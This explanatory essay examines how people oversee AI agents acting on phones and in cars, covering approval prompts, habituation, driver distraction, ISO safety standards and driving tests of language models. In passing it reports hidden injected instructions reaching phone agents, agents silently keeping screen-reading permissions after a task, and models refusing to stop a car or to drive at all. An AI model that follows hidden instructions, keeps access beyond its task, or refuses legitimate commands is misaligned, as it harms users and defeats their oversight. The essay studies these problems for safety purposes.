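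Google's advice on watching is hard to follow. Its help page calls monitoring the most important protection, but its announcement promotes the feature as working in the background while people keep using their phones. Somebody writing an e-mail in the foreground isn't monitoring a grocery order. Google's product page, *Task Assistance with Gemini*, promises both to save users' mental energy and to leave them in complete control of every action. Most people will probably look only at the final screen. They can catch a wrong total there, but somebody in a hurry can easily miss a wrong branch of the same restaurant.

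Watching may become even harder on watches, whose screens are too small to show a full shopping cart. According to Google's *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*, Gemini Intelligence, which includes this automation, is due to reach watches, cars and glasses later in 2026.

Apple's Siri can reach other companies' apps through App Intents, an interface through which developers offer named functions. A developer can make a function ask for confirmation before it runs, or require the owner to unlock the phone first. Developers know which of their functions cost money, but a careless developer can leave out the confirmation. Siri normally shows the text of a dictated message before sending it, and users can turn this step off with a setting called Automatically Send Messages.

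### The Doubao phone and the apps that shut it out

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, went further in December 2025 with its Doubao Phone Assistant. The assistant came built into the Nubia M153, a phone that the Chinese maker ZTE sold in small numbers to developers and people in the industry. Li, Lv and Zheng (2025), in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, explain that it held a permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which phone makers usually reserve for their own system software. This let the assistant read the screen and simulate touches in other companies' apps.

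ByteDance's white paper, in the English translation in Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025), promises confirmation for operations that involve sensitive data and a second confirmation for six high-risk categories:

- permissions and privacy
- money and transactions
- control of the system and device
- operations with legal requirements
- risky actions that can't be reversed
- health data

The Doubao team also said that the assistant uses INJECT_EVENTS only with the user's explicit consent and doesn't make payments or verify identity on the user's behalf.

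These approval steps didn't satisfy the app companies. Within days, owners who used the assistant to operate WeChat were logged out and saw a message about an abnormal login environment. Two large banks, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank, told users of their apps to disable the assistant before continuing. Caixin Global (2025) reported that the restrictions spread to the shopping app Taobao, the payment service Alipay and the game Honor of Kings. WeChat denied taking deliberate action and suggested the assistant had triggered its existing security controls.

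Commercial rivalry surely played a part, since an owner whose agent does the shopping doesn't see an app's advertisements. But the banks also had a security problem. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) reports that they couldn't tell the agent's actions from the user's. An app's "Are you sure?" screen works only if a person answers it. When software can press every button, the bank's record of a confirmed transfer no longer shows that the customer saw the amount.

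On 5 December, ByteDance announced that it would curb the assistant's automated collection of points and rewards, tighten limits on its use in banking and payment apps, and suspend its use in some competitive games (China Daily, 2025). ByteDance also withdrew the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. The owners' approval had not been enough, because the app makers also had a say.

The second Doubao phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale on 16 September 2026 from 5,999 yuan, according to TechNode's *Nubia NaviX Ultra, the second-generation Doubao Phone, launches from RMB 5,999* (2026). Under a new protocol called SAEP, app developers can refuse all screen automation or only certain actions, such as posting or deleting content. For the first 30 days, the assistant can operate only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and apps whose developers have agreed. After that, it will gradually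 gain access to apps whose developers haven't replied, according to each app's risk, but not to apps whose developers refused.

Reviewers' tests show what the new phone won't do for the user. In *一手实测努比亚“豆包AI手机”，支付环节交还用户执行* ("A first-hand test of Nubia's Doubao AI phone: payment goes back to the user"), 吕 (2026) asked the assistant for a hot latte. It couldn't use Taobao's delivery service or the shopping app JD, so it suggested ByteDance's own Douyin. After the reporter agreed, it picked a branch of the Luckin coffee chain and left the payment to the reporter. It refused to answer a WeChat message because of the risk to the account.

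It also refused to book train or air tickets, because that requires an identity card and a payment password. Yet 智东西's review of the same phone, *5999元，努比亚“二代豆包手机”首发深度体验，Agent Phone成了？* (2026), describes it booking through the railway's app and a hotel site, leaving only the payment to the user. 智东西 had tried the phone before its release, so the 30-day restriction may explain the difference.

The assistant also lets users redirect a task, which is often more useful than stopping it. In HK01's *全球首款豆包AI智能體手機Nubia NaviX Ultra 可跨App全自動執行* ("The first Doubao AI agent phone works across apps"), a reviewer interrupted one task to ask for a flight to Shanghai, then added a preferred airline and airport during the search. The reviewer chose the flight by hand before the assistant resumed the first task. Booking a ride from the locked phone required a fingerprint, even if the phone had recognised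 the owner's voice.

Approval given long in advance is the weak point. 吕 found that rides with the taxi service Caocao work once the user has switched on password-free payment. That one decision covers every later ride, including one to the wrong station. Ren Longlong, a law lecturer quoted in an earlier article on phone agents (王, 2025), advises people to turn off password-free payment for these agents.

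### How much there is to catch

Nubia claims that its NaviX Ultra successfully follows instructions to operate the phone more than 80% of the time. Even at that rate, as many as one in five attempts could fail. Many of those failures will be harmless, such as the agent getting stuck in a menu.

*MobileWorld*, a public test released in December 2025, gave agents 201 tasks in 20 Android apps. Most tasks involved more than one app, and some required the agent to ask a simulated user for missing information. The best system at release, which combined several components, completed 51.7% of the tasks, and the best single model completed 20.9%. Newer models will do better. On AndroidWorld, an older test with shorter tasks, agents were already completing more than 90% of the tasks by then.

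A *MobileWorld* task takes about 28 steps on average. If one step in 100 is wrong and errors are independent, about a quarter of tasks of that length contain a wrong step. A user who catches half of the wrong steps misses at least one wrong step in about 13% of these tasks.

An agent can also keep its access to the screen after a task ends, which no progress window shows. Sacks describes a study of six phones with AI agents by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank. The agents worked through accessibility permissions, which give access to everything on the screen, and turned them on without notifying users. Some phones switched the permission off after the task, but others left it on after hailing a ride, so the passenger could check the car and the fare without learning that the agent could still read the screen.

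### Whether people catch an agent's errors

Two recent experiments tested how well people could oversee an agent. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with a simulated assistant on six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and making a credit card payment. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Depending on their group, participants could change the plan, intervene during the steps, do both or do neither. The arrangement worked well when the plan was good and people took part in carrying it out, but participants too easily trusted plans that merely looked plausible. Users could easily make the same mistake with Gemini's action plan, which they review before any app opens.

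In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied the record of steps that a computer-operating agent leaves behind. In three user studies, they found that people had trouble checking these records in their usual form, then tested a new display meant to make errors easier to find. Participants found errors faster with the new display and felt more confident in their judgments, but were hardly more accurate. A maker that asked customers whether the display helped would therefore get a misleading answer.

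In both studies, participants knew their job was to judge the agent. Someone ordering groceries while cooking dinner has less reason to look closely. Neither study tested what happens after months of prompts that were nearly all fine, which is the usual situation for a phone owner.

### Why people stop reading prompts

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured it by recording people's brain activity and eye movements as they viewed security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a three-week field experiment, the researchers then showed people warnings about privacy permissions as they installed apps on their own phones. People heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller for those whose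 warnings kept changing in appearance.

Rare errors are hard to spot even when people are looking for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in 100 did.

Suppose 1 in 100 of an assistant's proposed actions is wrong, the assistant asks for approval before each one, and users catch half of the errors. Then 1 action in 200 still goes wrong. The table shows the outcomes of 1,000 actions as users' attention falls.

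| Share of errors the user catches | Wrong actions stopped | Wrong actions that go through |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5, or 1 in 200 |
| 20% | 2 | 8, or 1 in 125 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 9.5, or about 1 in 105 |

In the last row, the user still answers 1,000 questions and is barely safer than with none.

Tapping "yes" without reading can be sensible when an error would do little harm. Suppose reading a prompt properly takes five seconds, one prompt in 100 contains an error, and the user catches half of the errors. Catching one error then means reading 200 prompts on average, which takes about 17 minutes. That is far too long for a wrong lamp, which wastes only seconds, but reasonable for an unlocked back door, which the earlier example valued at an hour. If the two prompts look the same, people who are used to approving lamp prompts unread will probably do the same for the door.

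Usage figures from programming seem to fit this pattern. In March 2026, Anthropic stated that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of prompts if only 1 action in 100 were wrong. The month before, Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that new users let the agent run without prompts in about 20% of sessions and very experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to approve fewer actions in advance and watch the agent work instead. Watching is far easier for programmers with the agent's work in front of them than for someone whose phone is ordering dinner in the background.

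### Who is in charge after tapping "yes"

Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin, defended the first Doubao phone by arguing that its owner authorises what it does. He compared the assistant with a map app that needs the user's location, and said it doesn't violate privacy if the user has given permission (心月, 2025). On this view, approval keeps the user in charge, and an app company that blocks the assistant overrides the owner's decision. Requiring no approval would hardly be better. Singapore Management University (SMU) relays a warning from its computer scientist Pradeep Reddy Varakantham about errors and accountability when agents act without approval.

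Critics answer that approval can shift the blame to a person who was never able to judge the action. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Google's help page gives this objection some force. It makes users responsible for Gemini's actions, including unexpected purchases, and on the same page warns that malicious instructions may be visible to the agent but hidden from them. Nobody can oversee what they can't see. (Whether such a clause holds up legally is a separate matter.)

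Each side is right about different actions. A person can judge a price, a recipient or a delivery address in a couple of seconds, so approving one is a real decision, but they can't judge a request for access to all screen content, because its effects depend on what the agent does later. Wang Yuan, a Chinese scholar of data law whom Sacks cites, wants consent to adapt as an agent's use of data changes, but he also warns that pop-ups stop working when there are too many.

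One remedy is to ask only about high-stakes or irreversible actions. Suppose an assistant takes 10,000 actions, 500 of them high-stakes, and gets 1 in 100 wrong in both groups, so it makes 5 high-stakes errors. If it asks about every action and users become so inattentive that they catch only 5% of errors, nearly all 5 go through. If it asks only about the 500 and users still catch half the errors, 2 or 3 go through, and users answer one-twentieth as many questions. This improvement depends on users staying attentive. Fewer prompts should slow habituation, but errors among them are still rare, so users may miss more than half. Conventional software can help by checking every action first and asking only when something looks unusual, such as an address the user has never used.

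The question should also state the concrete effect. "Pay 86 yuan for four lattes, delivered to your old office?" lets the user spot two likely mistakes that "Allow the assistant to continue?" would hide. The figures and names have to come from the app's order, because a model that has misread the cart will repeat its error in the question. Phones have had a technical basis for this for years. *Android Protected Confirmation* (Danisevskis, 2018) describes a Google feature that passes control to a protected screen outside the main operating system, which displays the transaction data and asks the user to confirm. An agent that taps buttons in ordinary apps should be unable to answer there on the user's behalf.

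For everything else, an easy undo helps more than another request for approval. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people can judge a result more easily than a proposed action. For example, someone may not know that "brightness 40" is too dark until they see the room. The *GoEX* design therefore lets the model act, lets the user undo the action, and limits the possible damage when the action can't be undone.

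Undoing an action requires an activity log with enough detail to restore the previous state. An entry should read "Heating changed from 19 to 22 degrees at 18:05, after the request 'I'm cold'" rather than just "Heating changed", so that the user can see what happened and the software can put the old value back. The entry should come from the device's record, not from the model. A phone agent's log should also group its taps by effect, because few people will read 28 lines to learn that the agent ordered milk.

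A log helps users correct a mistake only if they open it in time. They can fix a wrong thermostat setting in the evening, but they need to catch a wrong grocery order before the shop packs it. Makers can put the irreversible step last and delay it for half a minute while showing a "cancel" button. They should also test whether each undo restores the previous state.

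## The attention of a driver who talks to an assistant

At 100 km/h, a driver who looks at a "cancel" button on the car's screen for two seconds travels about 56 metres without seeing the road. Progress views and activity logs, which help phone owners oversee an agent, are therefore of little use while driving. The driver can still listen and speak, but following a spoken report, judging whether it is right and answering it all take attention, even when the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are on the wheel.

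### Cognitive distraction and how researchers measure it

Cognitive distraction occurs when thinking about something else takes a driver's attention away from driving. Voice control reduces visual distraction (eyes off the road) and manual distraction (hands off the wheel), but a driver who is working out how to word a message can look straight at a brake light and still react late.

Nobody can observe attention directly, so researchers infer it from several measures, each with a weakness.

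| Measure | What researchers record | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | How long the driver takes to brake for a hazard or respond to a signal | Drivers in a test expect something to happen |
| Lane keeping | How much the car's position in the lane varies | A distracted driver may hold the lane very steadily |
| A second task | How well the driver does an extra task, such as pressing a button whenever a small light comes on | The extra task takes attention too |
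| Workload ratings | The driver's own scores for mental demand, time pressure and frustration | Drivers tend to underestimate their distraction |

Lane keeping is a poor measure of a driver's attention. Engström, Markkula and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Cognitive Load on Driving Performance*, reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that mental load mainly harms the parts of driving that need deliberate control, while automatic skills such as staying in lane are unaffected or even improve. A driver who stays in lane well may therefore still be slow to notice a child stepping into the road.

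Speaking may also demand more attention than listening. Fujita Health University's *How Talking Slows Eye Movements Behind the Wheel* describes laboratory experiments, without any driving, in which talking delayed and slowed rapid eye movements but listening did not. If the result holds on the road, a question from the assistant takes more of the driver's attention than a statement of the same length, because the driver has to answer it.

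### Older voice systems

David Strayer and colleagues at the University of Utah did the best-known research on voice control in cars, funded by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. In their 2013 study, volunteers did a series of tasks in a laboratory, then in a driving simulator, and finally in a specially equipped car in a residential area. The tasks included listening to the radio, talking to a passenger, using a hand-held phone and dictating to a speech-to-text system (The Register, 2013). Dictation distracted drivers more than talking to a passenger did. It also slowed their reactions, according to Scientific American's *Hands-Free Interactive Electronics Still Distract Drivers*.

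In the laboratory, people without a distracting task reacted in about 460 milliseconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 13 metres in that time, and each extra tenth of a second adds nearly 3 metres.

In 2015 the Utah researchers reported that drivers can stay distracted after they finish talking to a voice system. They tested the systems in ten car models. Drivers remained impaired for more than 15 seconds after using even the least distracting systems, according to Fortune (2015), and for up to 27 seconds after using the worst, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Siri and Friends Keep Distracting Drivers Up to 27 Seconds Later*. At 40 km/h, the speed in the test, a car travels 300 metres in 27 seconds.

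These numbers don't carry over directly to language-model assistants, because the older systems often misheard drivers and required particular phrases. The best systems in the 2015 test made fewer errors and needed less of the driver's time, so an assistant that understands a request the first time should be less distracting. But a language model can talk about anything for as long as the driver likes, which the older systems could not do.

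### Steadier driving with CARA

A simulator study suggests that such conversations might even help. In *ChatGPT on the Road*, Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) had 40 people each complete three drives of about 15 minutes: one without an agent, one with an agent that spoke only prepared sentences, and one with CARA (Conversational Automotive Response Agent), which ran on GPT-4 in the ChatGPT app. Every drive included four unpleasant events, such as a dog running into the road or a car cutting in.

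After each event, a hidden operator triggered a sympathetic remark, which was the same for both agents. Drivers could also talk freely with CARA, but not with the other agent, after saying "Hey, CARA". This was optional, and a few people never did it.

Drivers were steadier with CARA. Their acceleration and braking varied about 15% less than without an agent, their sideways acceleration 22% less and their lane position 16% less. All three also varied less than with the prepared sentences. Of the 39 people whose answers counted, 25 liked CARA best, 12 preferred no agent and 2 preferred the prepared sentences.

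Yet CARA failed to handle about 35% of requests adequately. It had little connection to the simulated car's navigation and entertainment systems, sometimes lost its internet connection, misheard words and responded late. Drivers still rated it as more competent than the other agent, but that agent couldn't answer any requests. CARA also scored much higher on emotional trust (3.77 against 2.63), but there was no significant difference in cognitive trust, which concerns whether people consider an agent capable and dependable.

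The steadier driving has several possible explanations. Bond and colleagues suggest that drivers chose easy moments to talk, since CARA left it to them to start conversations. Talking may also have kept them alert on a dull road. The finding by Engström and colleagues suggests a less welcome possibility, that drivers steered more steadily because they were distracted. Bond and colleagues measured neither reaction times to the events nor mental workload, so their results can't show which explanation is right. Smoother braking is also ambiguous, because a driver who brakes gently for a dog may have seen it early or may have braked too little.

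The conditions also favored the drivers, who were 24 on average and drove a route with no turns. None of them had used ChatGPT's voice feature while driving before, so novelty may have raised the ratings. Drivers asked CARA to operate something in the car in only 4 of the 251 remarks that Bond and colleagues sorted by topic, while 78 were miscellaneous questions, such as what degree an astronaut needs. The study is good evidence that chatting need not make driving less steady in a simulator, but it provides almost no evidence about drivers who have to check whether an assistant has carried out a request correctly, such as opening the right window.

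### How demanding a current assistant is

Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, took measurements that the CARA study lacked. They tested 32 licensed drivers with Gemini Live, the conversational form of Google's Gemini, and recorded response times, eye movements and the drivers' own ratings.

Talking to Gemini Live took about as much mental effort as a hands-free phone call, which is more than following directions on a screen but less than a deliberately hard test that combines arithmetic with memorising. Longer conversations didn't become more demanding as they went on. Drivers' glances away from the road averaged well under two seconds, the limit that American federal guidelines recommend, and drivers rated the distraction low.

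This is reassuring if hands-free calls are acceptable, but an earlier comparison that Bond and colleagues discuss found that drivers made more errors on a hands-free phone than while talking to a passenger. The passengers could see the road, and they paused or changed the subject when the traffic got difficult. A current assistant may therefore be as demanding as a caller, without adjusting to the traffic as a passenger would.

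Glances that are short on average can still include a few long ones. Bond and colleagues cite a study of 100 cars on ordinary roads in which glances of 1.7 seconds or more significantly raised the risk of an accident.

Google also had an interest in the outcome. Exponent, a consulting firm, describes what appears to be the same evaluation as work that helped Google check Gemini against the federal guidelines. The measurements may still be accurate, but it would be useful for researchers without a stake in the product to repeat them. They could also test whether drivers notice the assistant's mistakes, as well as whether they can hold a conversation with it.

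### Silent work or spoken progress

Newer assistants carry out tasks as well as converse, and a request with several steps can leave the driver waiting. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026), a study from BMW, LMU Munich and Augsburg University, examines whether the assistant should report its progress aloud or stay quiet until it has finished.

Forty-five people from a car company sat in a stationary model of a car and read requests aloud. In the shorter task, the assistant planned a route to work with a stop at a McDonald's, which took three steps and 26 seconds. In the longer task, it found a man in the contacts, looked up his address in an e-mail, checked the battery and added a charging stop, which took six steps and 45 seconds.

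The silent version made a click, displayed "I am planning..." and then stayed silent until it gave a full answer. In the longer task, the answer began after 33 seconds and lasted 12. The other version spoke about every five seconds ("I have found Lukas Bergheim in your contacts") and ended with a shorter summary. Both versions finished at the same time. Each participant tried both versions and both tasks, once while sitting in the car and once while keeping a simulated car in its lane with mouse clicks.

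Spoken progress reports made the assistant seem much faster. For the longer task, people rated its speed at about 5.0 out of 7 with the reports and 3.6 without them. Trust rose by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Kirmayr and colleagues had expected the extra speech to increase workload, but workload ratings fell by about 4 points out of 100. Most of the drop came from lower frustration, and mental demand didn't change significantly, so the reports apparently made waiting less annoying without making driving easier.

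People came to trust one version more although it was no more reliable. All the responses were prepared in advance, and both versions did the same work equally well. A progress report is useful for oversight if it lets a driver hear "Lukas Bergmann" and stop the assistant before it looks up the wrong address. Kirmayr and colleagues didn't include such errors, so their study can't show whether anyone would catch them.

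The study also can't show an effect on safety, because the participants rated their own workload and the outcomes did not include how well they kept the car in its lane. The task, clicking a mouse to correct a drifting car, was also much simpler than driving through a town.

### What drivers complain about

In interviews after the experiment, people disagreed about how much the assistant should talk. Some wanted every report, even with music on. Others preferred a single summary during a podcast or a conversation with a passenger, and one said, "I should be able to tell it not to talk." Paul Barker, the editor of the British magazine Auto Express, rejects the idea of chatting with his car at all while driving in his June 2026 article *Yes AI is clever, but I don’t want a conversation*.

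In September, Wanjala collected complaints about Gemini in Android Auto, including slow responses, wrong answers and inconsistency (*Android Auto Users Aren't Happy With Gemini*, 2026). One user's request to text an arrival time to their wife worked one day, but the next day Gemini replied that it couldn't do this. Such unreliability also takes attention, because the driver has to repeat or rephrase the request, or wonder whether the message was sent.

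None of this is accident data, and annoyance is a poor measure of distraction. A driver who enjoys playing trivia with the assistant has no reason to complain, but may be paying less attention to the road than a driver who finds the assistant irritating and switches it off.

### Short replies and the need to check

The complaints and the progress study favour opposite approaches, and both have merit. Suppose a driver asks for 22 degrees and the assistant answers, "I've turned the temperature up to 22 degrees for you. Let me know if you'd like anything else adjusted." At an ordinary speaking rate, that takes about eight seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels more than 200 metres. Saying only "22 degrees" takes little more than one second and still lets the driver notice if the assistant heard the wrong number. A beep would be even shorter, but it would sound the same whether the assistant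 had set 22 degrees or 27.

The useful part of a reply is the detail that could be wrong, such as the number, the name or the window, and the assistant can leave out the rest. For a message, "To Anna: ten minutes late. Send?" contains everything the driver needs to check.

Some requests can't be shortened so easily. An assistant that has found three chargers with different prices and detours has to either explain the choice or make it for the driver. By the earlier rule, it should ask if guessing would be worse for the driver on average than asking, but in a car the burden of a question changes from one moment to the next. Suppose the wrong charger would add ten minutes and the assistant has a 5% chance of picking it, so guessing adds 30 seconds on average. On an empty motorway, a question that burdens the driver as much as a 5-second delay is worth asking. While the driver is merging into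 traffic, the same question may be as bad as a delay of a minute or more, so the assistant should wait. It can usually ask half a minute later without any loss, unless the exit for the charger comes first.

Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, makes a similar argument about partly automated cars, which sometimes hand control back to the driver. A question can use up the attention that a manoeuvre needs, so it is worth asking only if the answer helps more than the distraction harms. Feng also argues that a driver who says "I'm ready" before roadworks may have understood the situation or may just be going along with the car. The same doubt applies when a driver who is looking for a gap in the traffic gives a quick "yes" to a payment.

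### Choosing the moment, the wording and the place

A car has plenty of information that could help an assistant wait for a quieter moment to speak, as a considerate passenger does. The assistant could hold back routine speech while the driver is indicating, braking hard or approaching a junction on the route. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) tested a rule of this kind in *When2Talk*, with 41 people in virtual reality. One voice announced every event of the ride immediately. The other spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on how important the event was and whether the person was watching the road or using a phone. People found the selective voice more appropriate and much less of an interruption, and they trusted the two voices about equally.

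The participants were passengers in a simulated self-driving car, however, so the study measured interruptions to watching and phone use, not to driving. The researchers had also decided in advance what the voice would do at each event. A real assistant would have to judge the traffic for itself, and it could misjudge a quiet-looking street where a ball has just rolled out between two parked cars. Some speech also can't wait, because a turn instruction or a report that the boot has come open is useless if it arrives 20 seconds late.

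Timing matters more for slow tasks. A driver can ask at an easy moment, which may have helped with CARA, but can't control when the answer arrives. In 45 seconds at 50 km/h, a car travels more than 600 metres, perhaps from an empty road to a busy crossing. The assistant should be able to hold a finished answer, and the driver should be able to silence it with one word or a button on the steering wheel.

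Fixed short replies are easier to get right than timing. For common commands, a maker can shorten the prepared sentences that guard against false reports to a few words. Drivers soon know what to expect and notice when a reply is different. Kirmayr and colleagues suggest going further, with sounds that drivers learn to associate with particular actions. A sound would suit a closing window, which the driver can also hear, but not a message with a name in it. People in their study wanted the assistant to say less as it proved reliable on routine tasks, but to keep checking with them about contacts and e-mails. That division is sensible, because setting the temperature correctly many times is no evidence that the assistant will choose the right contact.

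The remaining option is to allow some functions only when the car is parked. These should include anything that requires reading or comparing, such as reviewing a shopping cart, setting up a routine or giving an app access to personal data. The assistant can still accept the request during the drive, prepare the order and show it when the driver parks.

Drivers will find this restrictive, and some will pick up their phones instead, which is worse than talking to the car. A maker should therefore keep the list short and leave simple messages and calls available by voice. Passengers are a harder case because they could safely check an order at 100 km/h, but only if the car can detect that they, and not the driver, are looking at the screen and answering.

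## Safety standards, law and liability

A carmaker can decide which voice functions work while the car is moving, but it also has to show that the whole car is safe enough before selling it. Its engineers can trace a window motor from the first requirement to the last test and then freeze the design. They usually can't do that with a language model, because another company chose the training text, trained the model for many unrelated tasks, and may replace it next year.

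In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, call the AI company's work "upstream" and the carmaker's "downstream". They describe the carmaker as responsible for the vehicle but with little say over the model's training and access to few of its technical details. The carmaker can select, test and monitor a model, and write instructions for it in plain text. Even the best models in the permission test by Afroze and colleagues broke some of their written rules, so the case for safety has to rest mainly on testing and on the software around the model.

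### What the three ISO documents require

Carmakers mostly work with three documents from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. ISO doesn't enforce them, but a carmaker that ignored them would have to justify that decision after an accident.

| Document | Hazard it deals with | Example with a voice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Something in the electronics malfunctions | The light controller crashes and the headlights go out |
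| ISO 21448 | Everything works as built, but the design isn't good enough | The assistant takes "all the lights" to include the headlights |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An AI component contributes to either problem | A new model version misreads a command that the old one understood |

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, bases the care required for a function on its risk level. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, explains controllability as a person's ability to override the system and avoid injury.

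In the usual scheme, severity is rated from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means hardest to control. The sum of the ratings gives the level: 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D, the strictest. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers rate a sudden loss of headlights 3 for severity, 3 for exposure and 2 for controllability, because the driver has a switch within reach. The total of 8 gives level B. If the maker moves the switch into a screen menu, controllability may become 3, which would raise the level to C. Removing a physical control can therefore make the rest of the system more expensive to develop.

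ISO 26262 works well for the light controller but poorly for the language model, because it assumes that engineers can state the correct behaviour and trace a failure to a fault. When the model responds to an unusual sentence with a plausible but wrong action, there may be no fault to repair. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the standard does not address nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing is broken.

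ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses that gap. Its examples of what can cause hazards include poor perception of the surroundings and decisions that differ from what people expect, which ISO considers especially relevant to machine learning. The manufacturer evaluates the hazardous situations it knows about, then looks for ones it hasn't thought of. According to Standards New Zealand, the standard covers foreseeable misuse, as well as communication with a back office if it can affect the vehicle's decisions and lead to a hazard.

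Engineers can list and reproduce the fog, glare and dirt that a camera has to cope with, but people can say anything to an assistant, so its maker has no obvious point at which to stop looking for dangerous sentences. It may also be unclear whether ISO 21448 applies. The standard concerns functions that depend on sensing a situation correctly, especially emergency intervention and automated driving, and an assistant that opens windows is at best a borderline case.

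ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. ISO explains that uses of AI differ too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements. Instead, the maker has to write an assurance argument for its own project, linking each safety claim to evidence. The document also covers the period after sale, including data from cars on the road, retraining and renewed approval.

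This document suits a language model better, but according to ISO's summary, its scope excludes the development of AI elements that aren't part of the vehicle, although it covers the vehicle's interactions with them. If the model runs on another company's server, the carmaker has to show that the car can cope with the model's output, but the document doesn't govern how the other company builds the model. ISO already lists the document for revision.

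### Talk2Drive and the model that would not stop

Feakins and colleagues tried to write such a safety argument for a language model that takes part in driving. They used Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. Their main claim was that a feature controlled by a language model is safe within its vehicle, and they examined the hazard of late steering.

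Feakins and colleagues traced this hazard to two causes. The first is that the model may not do what the driver and designers intend, which ISO/PAS 8800 calls a problem of value alignment. To address this, the argument must include evidence that the maker chose a suitable model, tested it in the vehicle's context and put safeguards around it. The second is that the model may be slow, which requires evidence about computing hardware, model choice and continuous monitoring. The researchers couldn't complete either part of the argument because the available evidence was too weak.

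Feakins and colleagues collected some of that evidence with Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns spoken requests into driving commands. Whisper, a speech-recognition model, transcribes the request. A language model then reads the transcript with a prompt for the current scenario and selects a script that would make the vehicle change lanes, slow down or stop. For each of four models, the researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop, ten each for a highway, an intersection and a car park.

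| Model | Average time from speech to script | Longest time | Agreed with Talk2Drive's keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the model alone | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

At 100 km/h, a car travels about 50 metres in the fastest model's average response time and nearly 3 kilometres in the slowest model's longest response time. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models which reason before answering are unsuitable for this work. Their figures support that conclusion for the Gemini model as they ran it, but results from one model on a remote server don't show that every reasoning model is unsuitable.

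GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest of the four models, but when the driver said "Stop here please", it responded "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The other three models selected the script for stopping. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, but it was Talk2Drive's default. Refusing to stop a moving car is dangerous, even though refusal is usually the cautious response and AI companies train models to refuse requests that look harmful.

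Speech recognition also made errors. In one run, Whisper returned an empty transcript for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 still issued a lane change to the left. An interlock that blocks any action after an empty transcript would have prevented this. In another run, Whisper turned an English sentence about leaving the car park into Welsh, but GPT-5.2 still selected the correct script.

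The last column of the table doesn't measure correctness. The keyword rule answers "Please speed up" with a change to the left lane, and a model that disagreed with it might have been more sensible. The researchers also spoke each command again for every model, so the models didn't always receive the same transcript. Feakins and colleagues present the test as proof that such failures exist, not as an estimate of how often they occur, and 30 commands per model are too few for such an estimate.

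### A language model drives a Corolla

In *DrivingBench*, published on 30 September, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) put language models in control of a 2022 Toyota Corolla that they had fitted with a commercial driver-assistance kit. They marked out a 127-metre course with cones in a car park. The models received camera images and chose the steering and a speed of up to 3.5 metres per second (about 13 km/h). A person sat in the driver's seat with a foot over the brake.

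Each command ran for a set time, and the car kept moving while the model worked out the next one. A model had up to three attempts in one conversation so that it could learn from its mistakes.

| Model | Share of the course completed, by attempt | Median time to issue a driving command |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49%, 100% | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9%, 10%, 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | 8%, 11%, 10% | 12.5 s |
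| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6%, 6%, 6% | 5.4 s |

GPT-6 Astra reached the finish zone 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command. Ramabadran and colleagues expect a person to need well under a minute. The safety driver ended all ten failed attempts by braking, eight of them at the first turn, where the models misjudged which side of a line of cones to drive on. When Astra steered, the car had typically moved 4 metres since the image it was using was taken.

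The models Sol and Grok described their own mistakes quite accurately after each attempt, then made much the same ones again. A manufacturer therefore can't treat a model's good explanation of an error as evidence that the model has stopped making that error.

During development, some models, especially Astra, often refused to drive, depending on how the researchers presented the task. A carmaker would therefore also have to test whether the model in the finished product is willing to act.

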